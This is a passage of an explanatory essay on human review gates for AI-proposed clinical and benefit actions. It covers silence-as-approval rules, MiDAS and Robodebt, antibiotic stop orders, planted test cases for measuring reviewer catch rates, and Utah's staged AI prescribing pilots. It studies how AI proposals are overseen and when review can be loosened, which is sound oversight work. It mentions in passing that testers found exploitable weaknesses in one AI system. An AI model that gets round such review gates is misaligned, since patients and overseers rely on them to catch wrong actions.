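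Routine proposals from the night still have to be reviewed, and the work can easily exceed the time available. Suppose the single physician works eight hours a day, with 12 proposals arriving each hour while she is working and three each hour during the 16 hours she is away. The overnight proposals add up to 48, but she has time for only 24 of them after reviewing the day's own. The backlog therefore grows by 24 a day, and before long most of the proposals in it will pass their deadlines. The clinic would need a second reviewer for part of the day, or would have to make the AI system combine and limit its overnight proposals.

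## Where silence has counted as approval, and where it has counted as refusal

Lawmakers and hospitals set rules for how to treat silence long before AI systems began proposing actions. These rules differ most in whose silence counts. An authority that fails to answer is like a reviewer who leaves a proposal unread, but an affected person who fails to answer is in a different position. Two of the worst failures of automated government came from treating an affected person's silence as an admission.

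| Rule | Who is silent | What follows | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU business permits | The licensing authority | The applicant has the permit | The applicant |
| US drug trials | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The trial may start | The company or researcher running it |
| Insurance requests in Kentucky and Michigan | The insurer | The request counts as approved | The patient |
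| Proposed US licences for AI medical providers | The state | The company gets a temporary licence | The company |
| Michigan's MiDAS system | The benefit claimant | The software finds fraud | The agency's budget |
| Australia's Robodebt scheme | The benefit recipient | The software raises a debt | The government's budget |
| Automatic stop orders in hospitals | The prescriber | The order for a catheter or drug ends | The patient, unless she still needs it |

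### Business permits in the European Union

Under Article 13(4) of the European Union's Services Directive, *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), a business that applies for permission to provide a service has that permission if the authority doesn't respond in time. The authority may extend the period once if the case is complex, but must give the applicant its reasons before the original period runs out. When it acknowledges an application, the authority must also warn the applicant that its silence will count as approval.

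Europe's main silence-as-approval directive protects small businesses from offices that never answer. National governments can make other arrangements for "overriding reasons relating to the public interest", including the interests of third parties. The directive does not cover healthcare services, so it excludes the cases where a mistaken permission is most likely to injure a patient.

Other European rules treat silence as a refusal. According to a 2023 questionnaire from ACA-Europe, an association of the EU's highest administrative courts, most legal systems use both models. When silence counts as a refusal, the applicant at least has a decision to challenge.

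Authorities have little reason to count the permits granted automatically when they don't reply. Without those counts, nobody can tell how many went to businesses that an official would have refused.

### Drug trials and drug sales in the United States

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States files an application with the FDA. The trial may start 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". The FDA often writes to say that a study may proceed, but the company does not have to wait for the letter.

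A trial that goes ahead on the FDA's silence still has other safeguards. An ethics committee has to approve it explicitly, each participant has to consent, and the FDA can halt it at any later time. A first trial also usually exposes few people, and the researchers watch them closely.

The United States once applied a similar rule to the sale of drugs. Under a 1938 law, an application to market a new drug took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly replied within the deadline that the evidence of safety was incomplete. Each reply restarted the 60 days. By late 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. If Kelsey had been ill or too busy to reply, thalidomide could have gone on sale in the United States because nobody had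 objected.

In 1962, Congress ended the rule that treated the FDA's silence as approval of a new drug. A company now needs the agency's explicit approval to sell one, even if the agency misses its deadline. Silence does permit a small, supervised trial, so the same agency works under both rules.

### Insurers that answer late

American health insurers often require a doctor to ask permission before a scan or operation. If an insurer missed the deadline for replying, Kentucky law used to count the silence as a refusal, so that the patient could begin an appeal. Under a 2019 amendment, the silence counts as approval of the care unless the insurer documents that circumstances beyond its control caused the delay. Michigan adopted a similar rule in 2022.

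Treating an insurer's silence as approval is the closest of the legal examples to proceeding on silence in a clinic, but the insurer is responding to a doctor who has usually examined the patient. Its silence removes a financial check and leaves the doctor's medical judgment in place. If the insurer should have refused, it bears most of the loss, although the patient may undergo a scan she did not need. When an AI system proposes raising her amlodipine dose, no doctor has judged the change, so proceeding on a physician's silence would remove the only clinical check.

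The rule is limited because state insurance law generally does not bind employers who pay their workers' medical bills directly, and their plans cover most Americans who get insurance through work. An insurer can also meet the deadline by refusing quickly, perhaps with software, which is one reason to also require that a clinician make every refusal. Figures are hard to find on how often care goes ahead because an insurer missed its deadline, or on whether patients do better as a result.

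### A licence by default for AI medical providers

Silence may soon count as approval for medical AI itself. The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures that would license companies to treat patients through AI. Some of these systems could diagnose and prescribe without a clinician reviewing each case.

The state would have 30 days to say whether an application was complete. If it did not respond in that time, the application would be treated as complete. The state would then have 90 days to grant or refuse the licence, or 120 if the company's plans for collecting data needed a research ethics review. If it missed that deadline, the company would receive a provisional licence after swearing, under penalty of perjury, that it met the minimum requirements for insurance, safety and reporting. The provisional licence would last 90 days or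 until the state made a final decision, whichever came first.

The Cicero Institute wants to prevent "bureaucratic pocket vetoes", in which officials block an application by never deciding it. It argues that shortages of doctors and long waits already harm patients, so delaying a decision is a choice to let that harm continue. The argument has merit, because any comparison between treating silence as approval and treating it as refusal should include the loss from withholding a good service.

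But the comparison must also include the harm from licensing an unsafe system, and one unanswered application could affect thousands of patients. The company's sworn statement would replace an official's examination of the evidence. Perjury law deters lying, but an honest company can be wrong about how safe its system is. The bill lets the state limit the number of patients or require physicians to review the first cases, but officials who have not reviewed an application have probably not set those limits either. If they stayed silent for another 90 days, the licence would lapse, perhaps in the middle of patients' treatment.

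The bill also makes general restrictions harder to adopt than permissions. A company could get a licence without anybody deciding to grant it, while a new rule that materially restricted what AI providers may do would need written findings and a two-thirds vote of an advisory board. The state could still discipline an individual company without that vote. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) objects that the two-thirds rule, a cap on damages and the bill's insurance mandates plainly serve the economic interests of AI companies. Utah's draft takes nearly the opposite approach to silence, since giving a clinician a chance to object would not count as review if the clinician didn't use it.

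According to Nonalgorithmic, version 2.1 of the bill appeared on 25 September 2026 and kept the 90-day rule, and earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa that year. The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* proposed a "board of autonomous medical practice" to license such companies. The *Clinical AI Services Act* is a draft with the same aim, posted by the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a mostly conservative group of state legislators whose model bills often reach several states. Posting a draft does not make it ALEC policy. The licensing scheme has no track record, so both its supporters and its critics rely on predictions.

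### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' reports. For some claimants, it spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks, so a person who had worked only part of the quarter could appear to have hidden income.

When the software found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire and allowed ten days for a reply. If none came, the software recorded a finding of fraud. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking because they no longer claimed benefits. The agency then demanded the money back plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, so an alleged overpayment of $1,000 could become a debt of $5,000 before interest. It collected the debts by taking wages and tax refunds.

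The agency stopped making fully automated findings in 2015 and later reviewed its cases.

| Fraud findings | Cases reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Made entirely by MiDAS | 40,195 | 85% |
| Made with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93% error rate often given in press reports comes from an earlier stage of the review, which covered 22,427 automated cases. In the final figures, about 34,000 automated findings were wrong, as were nearly 10,000 findings in which a person had taken part. Even with a person involved, the agency was wrong almost half the time. The table does not prove that human involvement halved the error rate, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of case.

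In 2019, a federal appeals court allowed claimants to sue officials for violating their right to due process, meaning fair notice and a fair hearing. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could also seek damages from the state. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, about seven years after the automated findings stopped.

A claimant's silence is much weaker evidence than a reviewer's. A caseworker knows that reading files is her job, and her manager can find out why she has not answered, but a claimant may not know that anyone has asked him a question. Even if the agency takes no action until the caseworker answers, the AI system may already have used the claimant's silence as grounds for its proposal. If it proposes ending his disability benefit because he "failed to respond", a caseworker who sees only those words may approve in good faith. The approval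 screen should show her where the agency sent the letter, whether he opened it, and what evidence would remain if she ignored his silence.

### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's government made a similar mistake on a larger scale with the scheme that became known as Robodebt, which began with a pilot in 2015 and ran largely automatically from 2016. The software compared the income people had reported every two weeks while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the figures seemed inconsistent, the government wrote to ask the person to confirm or correct the tax figure. If they did not reply, or could not find old payslips, the software divided the annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt.

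Suppose a student lived on benefits and earned nothing for the first half of a year, then worked for the second half and earned A$26,000. Her income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so the software would have calculated A$1,000 of undeclared income for each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings, which people who claim benefits for part of a year seldom have.

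The government sent its letters about Deanna Amato's debt to an old address, so she learned of the debt only when it took her tax refund. When officials later checked her actual pay, they found that she owed almost nothing. In November 2019, the Federal Court declared, with the government's agreement, that the demand had no proper legal basis. Shortly before the declaration, the government had stopped raising debts from averages alone.

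The Federal Court approved a settlement for a much larger group in 2021. By then the government had acknowledged wrongly claiming about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collecting about A$751 million of it. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation to the refunds, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. In its July 2023 report, a royal commission, which is a public inquiry that can compel evidence, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

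Robodebt has no error rate comparable to Michigan's, because in most cases nobody worked out what the person had actually earned. In early 2017 the government acknowledged that about one in five people who received a first letter were found to owe nothing after they replied with an explanation. People who never saw the letter did not get that correction, so the scheme was probably least accurate for those who did not reply.

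In both countries the agency gained when claimants did not reply. Any letter that went astray could produce a debt, so the agency had little financial reason to find the right address. A benefit agency should have to show that a claimant received its question before it uses his failure to reply, and even then it should treat his silence as a reason to telephone him.

### Catheters that come out unless someone objects

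Hospitals treat silence as refusal for some treatments that staff might otherwise forget to end. A urinary catheter, a tube that drains the bladder, can cause an infection if left in too long, and physicians sometimes lose track of which patients have one. An automatic stop order ends the permission for the catheter after a set time or when the patient no longer meets certain criteria. The catheter can then stay in only if someone decides that the patient still needs it.

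This rule resembles an approval that expires, because the catheter is a continuing intervention and keeping it in requires a fresh reason. The rule may look like proceeding on silence, since removing the catheter is an action, but here silence ends an intervention.

Loeb and colleagues tested such orders in a randomised trial at three Ontario hospitals, published in 2008. They assigned 692 patients with recently inserted catheters to either usual care or a prewritten order to remove the catheter if specified criteria were absent. Patients assigned the order spent 1.69 fewer days with an unnecessary catheter and 1.34 fewer days with a catheter overall.

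Shorter catheterisation did not clearly prevent infections: 19.0% of patients with a stop order developed one, compared with 20.2% of those who received usual care. The result was compatible with anything from a one-third reduction to a one-third increase in infections. According to an editor's note in *Automatic stop orders reduced duration of indwelling urinary catheterisation in hospital*, infection data were available for fewer than 80% of the patients. Staff had to reinsert the catheter in 8.6% of the stop-order group and 7.0% of the usual-care group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

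Pooled results are more favourable. *Reducing unnecessary urinary catheter use and other strategies*, a review covering research up to October 2012, combined 11 studies and found that reminders and stop orders cut infections per 1,000 catheter-days by 53%. *Strategies to prevent catheter-associated urinary tract infections in acute-care hospitals*, a 2022 update of professional guidance, still cites that figure. However, five of the 11 studies also included efforts to insert fewer catheters, so the reduction can't all be attributed to stop orders. The review also measured infections per day of catheter use, whereas the Ontario trial reported the share of patients infected.

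The evidence is less clear on whether a default works better than a reminder. An earlier pooled analysis by Meddings and colleagues, summarised in Infection Control Today's *Reminders, Stop Orders Can Help Reduce CAUTI Rates*, found a statistically significant fall in the time patients spent catheterised with stop orders but not with reminders. The estimated effect of reminders was larger but much less certain, so the analysis does not show that stop orders are better.

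A much bigger trial could help settle the matter. MedPath's registry entry, *Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Catheter Associated Urinary Tract Infections*, describes a randomised comparison involving 79,369 patients at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. In one arm, catheter orders expired after 48 hours unless a clinician acted, and an alert warned the care team, while in the other, orders did not expire. The trial ended in April 2023, according to BiotechHunter's entry of the same title, but neither entry gives results.

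### Antibiotics that stop by themselves

Stopping an antibiotic too early can be far more dangerous than removing a catheter too early, but hospitals use automatic stop orders for antibiotics because long courses encourage resistant bacteria and cause side effects. Public Health Ontario's 2016 guide, *Antimicrobial Stewardship Strategy*, gives five or seven days as typical limits for treating an infection. It also warns that a drug should never be stopped without the prescriber knowing.

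The main danger is that a patient loses a drug she still needs. In 1991, Cleary and colleagues reported six such mistakes at one hospital in a year. Four of the patients stayed in hospital longer, and the interruption may have contributed to one death.

Dutcher, Yeager and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing an intervention to improve the safety of automatic stop orders*, studied three University of Pennsylvania hospitals where antibiotics stopped automatically after seven days. From November 2015, a pharmacist reviewed every newly expired order and contacted the patient's clinician if the stop seemed accidental. Pharmacists made 401 such contacts in 13 months, and clinicians restarted the drug in 295 cases. Fifty-nine of the contacts concerned the most dangerous infections, such as sepsis or infection of a heart valve, and 52 of these led to a restart. Without the check, a clinician's silence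 could have interrupted treatment for a life-threatening infection about once a week.

The hospitals also taught prescribers to use an existing 90-day order for long-term drugs. The share of missed doses of one such drug, low-dose co-trimoxazole, fell from 8.4% to 6.2%. These percentages are approximate because Dutcher and colleagues assumed that every gap in treatment was accidental and compared two periods without a control group. The pharmacists' work took only 33 to 67 hours in total.

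A children's hospital caught most unintended antibiotic stops before they affected treatment. *Effectiveness and safety of mandatory antimicrobial indications and durations* (Wirtz, Burns and Lee, 2020) describes a rule that made doctors state how long each antibiotic should last. Pharmacists received a list of drugs due to stop, and the hospital's antibiotic team followed up if a stop date still didn't match the doctor's intention. The team prompted a new order in 7.3% of cases. Accidental stops caused missed doses in 0.07%, or three orders, and harmed nobody. Missed doses were rare largely because people checked the default stops.

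Some hospitals have used stop orders with less checking. *Stop in Time*, a review of antibiotics for newborns, describes a unit where the drugs stopped without an alert unless a clinician wrote a new order. Babies received less antibiotic and adverse events did not increase. The rule covered the first week of life, when the infections the antibiotics guard against are uncommon, so most of the babies probably did not need more treatment. Oliver, Quinn and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Four-Day Automatic-Stop Orders on the Duration of Antibiotic Treatment*, likewise found no safety concerns among 362 adults after a community hospital brought back a four-day limit. The median course fell from 6.2 days to 5. But the policy excluded meningitis, bloodstream infections and other conditions in which an accidental stop would be most dangerous, and 362 patients are too few to rule out rare but serious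 harm.

The benefits can also fade. At a Toronto children's hospital, a 72-hour stop date for two powerful antibiotics initially cut the share of courses lasting more than 72 hours from 44% to 38%. Dash, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Impact of Automatic Stop Orders on Prolonged Broad Spectrum Antimicrobial therapy*, found that the reduction did not last over the following six years. About nine in ten prescriptions were appropriate in the two years they examined more closely, so there may have been little unnecessary treatment left to prevent. Parker, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of an Automatic 36-hour Stop Order on Empiric Meropenem Usage*, report that clinicians at an Indiana children's hospital used an optional stop order in only 23.3% of admissions, and that the amount of meropenem patients received did not change.

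Public Health Ontario notes that a stop order can also fail because a doctor who does not know the patient may reorder the drug without asking whether it is still needed. The renewal is then an approval in name only, and the course runs longer than a thoughtful doctor would have chosen. An authorisation gate that sends back every expired proposal would similarly tempt reviewers to approve without checking. A clinic can reduce that temptation by sending the proposal to someone who knows the patient, with the new facts at the top of the screen.

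### Approval and veto in simulators

Unlike the rules above, experiments with uncrewed aircraft have compared approval with veto for the same decisions. In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had people supervise several simulated aircraft that were searching for targets. The researchers varied the number of aircraft and the reliability of the software's advice, and compared three ways of sharing the work: manual control, software that acted only with the operator's consent, and software that acted unless the operator intervened.

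Performance was better with consent than with either alternative, which is evidence against the assumption that asking for approval must slow people down so much that they do worse. A likely explanation is that consent spared operators the routine work of manual control but still made them look at each action, although the experiment could not isolate that cause.

A later simulation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had mixed results. One operator managed four aircraft that had to destroy targets on a schedule, with four levels of help from software. At the highest level, the software acted unless the operator vetoed it. Operators did best on several measures at that level, but they also showed signs of automation bias and more often let the software destroy a friendly target. A veto can therefore improve the average result while increasing the worst errors, which a hospital might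 miss if it judged its authorisation step by average waiting time or blood pressure.

The results carry over to clinics only in part. The operators sat at a screen with nothing else to do, decided within seconds or minutes, and faced no real consequences. A physician may have two days to review a dose increase, fitting the review in between appointments, and an error may not become visible for weeks. Most importantly, the operators were always present, so one who did not veto an action had usually had the chance to see it. The experiments compare two ways of using an attentive person's judgment, so we can learn very little from them about what happens when that person is on leave.

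### Who pays for the silence

In Kentucky, an insurer that answers late has to pay for the care, so it has a reason to answer on time and the patient does not suffer for its delay. Under MiDAS and Robodebt, by contrast, the agencies chose the deadline, the address and the wording of the letter, and they collected money when nobody replied. Continuing the man's disability payments until a caseworker decides would follow the Kentucky pattern.

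This is harder to arrange when no money passes between the silent party and the person at risk. If a state ignores an application under the Cicero bill, the company gains and patients bear the risk. If a doctor forgets to renew an antibiotic, the patient bears the risk. Fining the doctor would not restore the missed doses, so the hospitals had a pharmacist review the case within hours. American drug trials have ethics committees and require participants' consent. Where a default could injure someone who had no part in the silence, the safer arrangements have a second person or body that checks and can act in time.

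The default also varies with risk within a single institution. The FDA allows a trial to begin if it raises no objection, but requires explicit permission before a sale. Hospitals exempt treatment for the most serious infections from their automatic stop orders. A clinic could similarly let a catheter order expire if nobody renews it, but not a norepinephrine order.

Designers most need a study that takes AI proposals no clinician or caseworker has answered, randomly assigns them to be held or carried out, and follows what happens to the patients or claimants, but none of this research did that. Michigan's error rates are known only because the agency reopened its cases, and for most people the Australian government never found out what they had earned. Few figures exist on deemed permits and deemed insurance approvals. The catheter trials measured what happens when a default ends a treatment,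 and the aircraft simulations tested operators who were paying attention.

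## Checking that a gate works and deciding when to loosen it

A clinic or agency has to find out from its own records whether its gate is preventing harm. The same records help it decide when an AI system is reliable enough for some actions to go ahead without prior approval.

### What to measure

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | A sudden change in the proposals or the reviewers | A high rate fits both an accurate AI system and an inattentive reviewer |
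| Time per review | Reviews too short to include reading the evidence | A reviewer can leave a file open without reading it |
| Changes made | Proposals that are nearly right, such as a dose slightly too high | Some edits only alter the wording |
| Unanswered share | Too few reviewers, or alerts that never arrive | A hurried reviewer can bring it to zero |
| Harm during holds | Strokes, falls or rent arrears while a proposal waited | Some of these would have happened anyway |
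| Outcomes of refused proposals | Good proposals that reviewers stopped | A patient may improve or worsen for unrelated reasons |

Clinics can easily neglect the last two measures because both require someone to follow the patient after the proposal has left the queue. Suppose the physician refuses to raise the 67-year-old woman's amlodipine, and three months later a colleague raises it because her readings still average 152/90. The refusal probably delayed better control of her blood pressure by three months. A clinic that never follows up will still hear about a fall after an approved increase, but it will regard a stroke after a refusal as ordinary illness.

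### Why a 99% approval rate proves little

Suppose two clinics each receive 1,000 proposals and approve 990 of them. To keep the example simple, neither stops any good proposals.

| | Wrong proposals | Stopped | Wrong proposals carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI system, careful reviewer | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Weaker AI system, inattentive reviewer | 50 | 10 | 40 |

Both clinics report a 99% approval rate, but only one is safe. Checking the refusals would not show which, because all ten at each clinic were correct. A clinic has to look for errors among its approvals or directly measure the share of wrong proposals that its reviewers catch.

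One way to check a gate is to have another clinician re-examine a random sample of cases without seeing the first reviewer's answers. If she finds 18 wrong proposals and the first reviewer had stopped 15 of them, his estimated catch rate is 83%. The estimate will be too high if both clinicians tend to miss the same difficult errors. The method is also slow when errors are rare, since she might have to read 1,000 cases to find 18.

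### Planted test cases

A planted test case is a deliberately wrong proposal that the clinic puts in the queue to see whether the reviewer stops it. Airport security uses the same method. Software adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, and notifies the screener straight afterwards that the image was a test.

If reviewers catch 42 of 50 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 84%, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from roughly 71% to 92%. Narrowing it to about five points either way would take roughly 200 planted errors. An agency that wants to compare two groups of claimants has fewer cases for each group, so the intervals are wider. If reviewers catch 21 of 25 planted errors in one group, the interval runs from 65% to 94%.

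The clinic can also use the catch rate to estimate how many errors got through. If reviewers correctly stopped 21 of 1,000 real proposals and catch 84% of errors, there were about 25 wrong proposals, of which about four reached patients. Using the ends of the catch rate's interval, the estimate ranges from two to nine errors reaching patients.

These estimates hold only if the planted errors resemble real ones. A test made of obvious overdoses would overstate how well physicians catch errors, so the clinic should copy the mistakes its AI system has made and report the catch rate for each kind separately.

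Planting too many errors also distorts the result, because reviewers who keep finding mistakes become more alert. If one in every 100 proposals contains a planted error, a physician who reviews 96 proposals a day would need about ten weeks to see 50 planted errors.

### Is it ethical to plant errors in live care?

If a reviewer misses a planted error, a patient could receive the wrong drug. The clinic should therefore plant errors only in proposals for invented patients, and the execution service should refuse any order for those patients even if a physician approves it. Before planting anything in the live queue, the clinic should approve a few test orders and confirm with the pharmacy that none arrived. A benefit agency needs a similar block on both payments and letters.

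Test cases also take time away from real patients. At four minutes each, 50 of them take more than three hours, so the clinic should pause them whenever urgent proposals are waiting.

Testing reviewers with planted cases also involves deceiving them. Reviewers can reasonably object to secret tests, but they can agree to a programme in which they know that planted cases exist but not which ones they are. Knowing this may make them more careful, which isn't a problem as long as the programme continues. The software should reveal each test as soon as the reviewer answers, so that she doesn't spend time trying to phone someone who does not exist.

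The results should not decide anyone's career. If five physicians share 50 cases, each sees ten, and the difference between missing one and missing three could easily be due to chance. A physician who fears punishment may also start refusing every unusual proposal, which would raise her catch rate but deny some patients treatment they need.

Testing reviewers in a separate session is safer than planting errors in their live queue, but people who know that every case is a test behave differently from people with a queue to clear. Live planting is worth the trouble where missing an error would cause severe harm, provided the system blocks the planted actions from being carried out.

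### Utah's staged pilots

Utah is trying to loosen human review in stages. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax particular state rules for one company, initially for up to 12 months, while it collects evidence.

Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions for common drugs, including amlodipine and lisinopril, but may not change a dose or start a new drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 even though it is titled a draft, sets out three phases of physician review. For the first 250 patients, physicians review renewals before the pharmacy receives them. For the next 1,000, they review renewals after they are issued. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

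The state has since tightened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions, and the Office must approve the move to the next phase. The change was sensible because, with 191 drugs on the original list, 250 renewals in total would have averaged little more than one per drug.

Nolla Health's system has a harder task, because it diagnoses mild acne and starts treatment, choosing from a short list of drugs applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after prescriptions are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The state's own description of such pilots instead requires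 two physicians to approve each prescription independently at first, and ends with monthly samples of at least 10%.

A third company, Legion Health, renews psychiatric drugs under numerical targets that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has published.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
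| Review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | 5% to 10% a month | Monthly random samples | Weekly samples |
| Needed to leave the first stage | Benchmarks named, but no figures in the signed agreement | Over 98% agreement with physicians | At least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" |

A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that obliges the software to hand the patient to a human.

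*States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase on 4 November 2026, with a practitioner authorising every request. The original term ran only to October, so the state has presumably extended it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla a term of 12 months from its launch. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla's system is now prescribing for some patients. It was approved only in the autumn, so it is probably still in the prior-approval stage.

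### What Doctronic's first results show

Utah has published results from Doctronic's first five months. The AI system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the remaining 9% they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.

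A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This figure is less impressive than it looks because either physician's agreement counted, so the second review could only raise it. A fairer check would also send the second physician some renewals that the first had approved, since she might find errors in them.

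Utah asks companies to compare how often physicians disagree with the AI system with how often they disagree with each other (the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*). The early results were good on this measure. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, describes the two rates of agreement as equal. The comparison is useful because competent doctors often differ, but two hurried physicians who approved everything would also agree perfectly with each other and with the software.

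The sample was small, and the reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. The physicians also judged each renewal from information the AI system had gathered. According to a comment in Drug Topics (2026), the system cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, whereas a pharmacist can. If the patient reports a reading from last year, the software and the physician may agree on a renewal that is wrong.

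Other findings were reassuring. Physicians considered 31% of the system's referrals to them overcautious, which is the safer kind of error. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. However, outside testers found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit (the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*).

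None of the benchmarks in Doctronic's agreement measures how often the physicians catch a wrong renewal. Without that figure, a 91% agreement rate is ambiguous in the same way as a 99% approval rate.

### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately, pending further discussion. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every renewal, and that patients who keep renewing without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

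The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials said that a physician was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot was already operating safely. They added that medical specialists had vetted the plan, that the state could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks, and that the board's role was advisory. They also objected that the letter, which 11 of the 14 members had signed, should have come out of a public meeting.

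Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, backed the board in May. It warned that physicians in busy settings may start approving the software's conclusions without scrutiny, and wanted boards to require records of when clinicians override or reject them. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, the physician Bressman (2026) objected that companies were defining their own benchmarks and deploying first, and proposed national licensing standards for AI. The state answers that its own officials must approve the benchmarks. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group, and the state has removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, including flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug.

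The state's reply reasonably defends the first phase if the physicians catch most errors, but it does not defend the later phases, when a wrong renewal could reach the patient before any physician sees it. The board's objection will therefore be strongest when Doctronic applies to enter those phases. In its letter, however, the board does not weigh the harm to patients who run out of a drug while waiting for an appointment, which weakens its position.

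### How much an error-free run proves

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no errors. The system may still make errors that happened not to occur in those 250. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* error-free cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is approximately

**p = 3 / n**

The bound is 1.2% for 250 cases and 3% for Nolla's 100 patients. These bounds assume that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only a share *c*, the bound becomes 3 / (*n* × *c*). The table sets *c* to the 83% that doctors achieved in the Imperial College simulation and to the one third that physicians caught when editing AI-drafted messages.

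| Cases with no error found | Reviewers catch all errors | Catch 83% | Catch a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.6% | 8.9% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.29% | 0.72% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 0.06% | 0.15% |

An error rate of 1.4% might be acceptable for an antihistamine, but Doctronic's list also includes apixaban, a blood thinner, where a wrong renewal can lead to a severe bleed. Suppose that happened once in 2,000 renewals. There would be an 88% chance of seeing no such case in 250 renewals, and a 54% chance of seeing none in 1,250. Across 100,000 renewals, about 50 patients would be badly hurt. Ruling out a rate that high would take about 6,000 renewals with no such case, or 7,200 if reviewers catch only 83% of them.

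Grouping drugs helps only if the drugs in a group carry similar risks. Doctronic's original list puts apixaban in the same class as aspirin. If the new groups follow those classes, 250 prescriptions could be mostly for aspirin and reveal little about apixaban.

Nolla's rule against missed hard stops treats severe errors separately from ordinary disagreements, which is better than relying on an overall agreement rate. But the strength of the evidence depends on how many patients should have triggered a hard stop. If only ten of the first 100 should have, and the software caught all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. The company can safely gather more evidence by running the software on invented patients. If the software missed none of 300 invented pregnancies, that upper limit would fall to 1%, although real patients describe themselves less clearly than invented ones.

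### When to loosen a gate

The designer's inequality for whether a gate is worth its cost (*e* × *H* × *c* > *R* + *D* + *S*) also gives a rough number of cases to require before removing it. After *n* reviews with no error found, the share of proposals that are wrong and that reviewers would catch is at most about 3/*n*. Even on that cautious assumption, the gate costs more than it saves once

**n > 3 × H / (R + D + S)**

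The number of clean cases a clinic needs before loosening the gate should depend on the drug. As an invented example, suppose reviewing and delaying a renewal costs $10 on average. If a wrong renewal of an antihistamine does $800 of harm on average, 240 clean cases are enough. If a wrong renewal of a blood thinner does $20,000 of harm, the clinic needs 6,000.

Passing this test is not sufficient. The clinic should also meet four other conditions:

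- It fixes the number of cases in advance and doesn't restart the count after each error until it gets a clean run. A system that is wrong 1% of the time has an 8% chance of getting through 250 cases without an error. With ten drug groups, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 57%.
- Planted cases show that its reviewers were catching errors during the run.
- Somebody who does not profit from loosening the gate checks the data and makes the decision.
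- It can still detect harm quickly afterwards and reach the patient in time to limit it.

Checking a sample of renewals afterwards is a weak substitute for the last condition. If a clinic issues 1,000 renewals a month and 0.5% are wrong, a 10% sample has only a 41% chance of including any of the five errors, so the clinic also needs reports from pharmacists, patients and hospitals. Utah's renewal pilots provide some of this by letting pharmacists refer any AI renewal to a physician.

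The benefit agency has much less room to loosen its gate. Its system is wrong in 5% of proposals to end an award, so if reviewers found no errors over a long period, that would suggest careless reviewers more than a reliable system. The agency should therefore keep requiring a caseworker to approve every termination.

### When to restore it

Evidence from an earlier run applies only while the software, the patients and the conditions stay much the same. The clinic should decide in advance which changes will make prior approval required again.

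| Event | What returns to prior approval |
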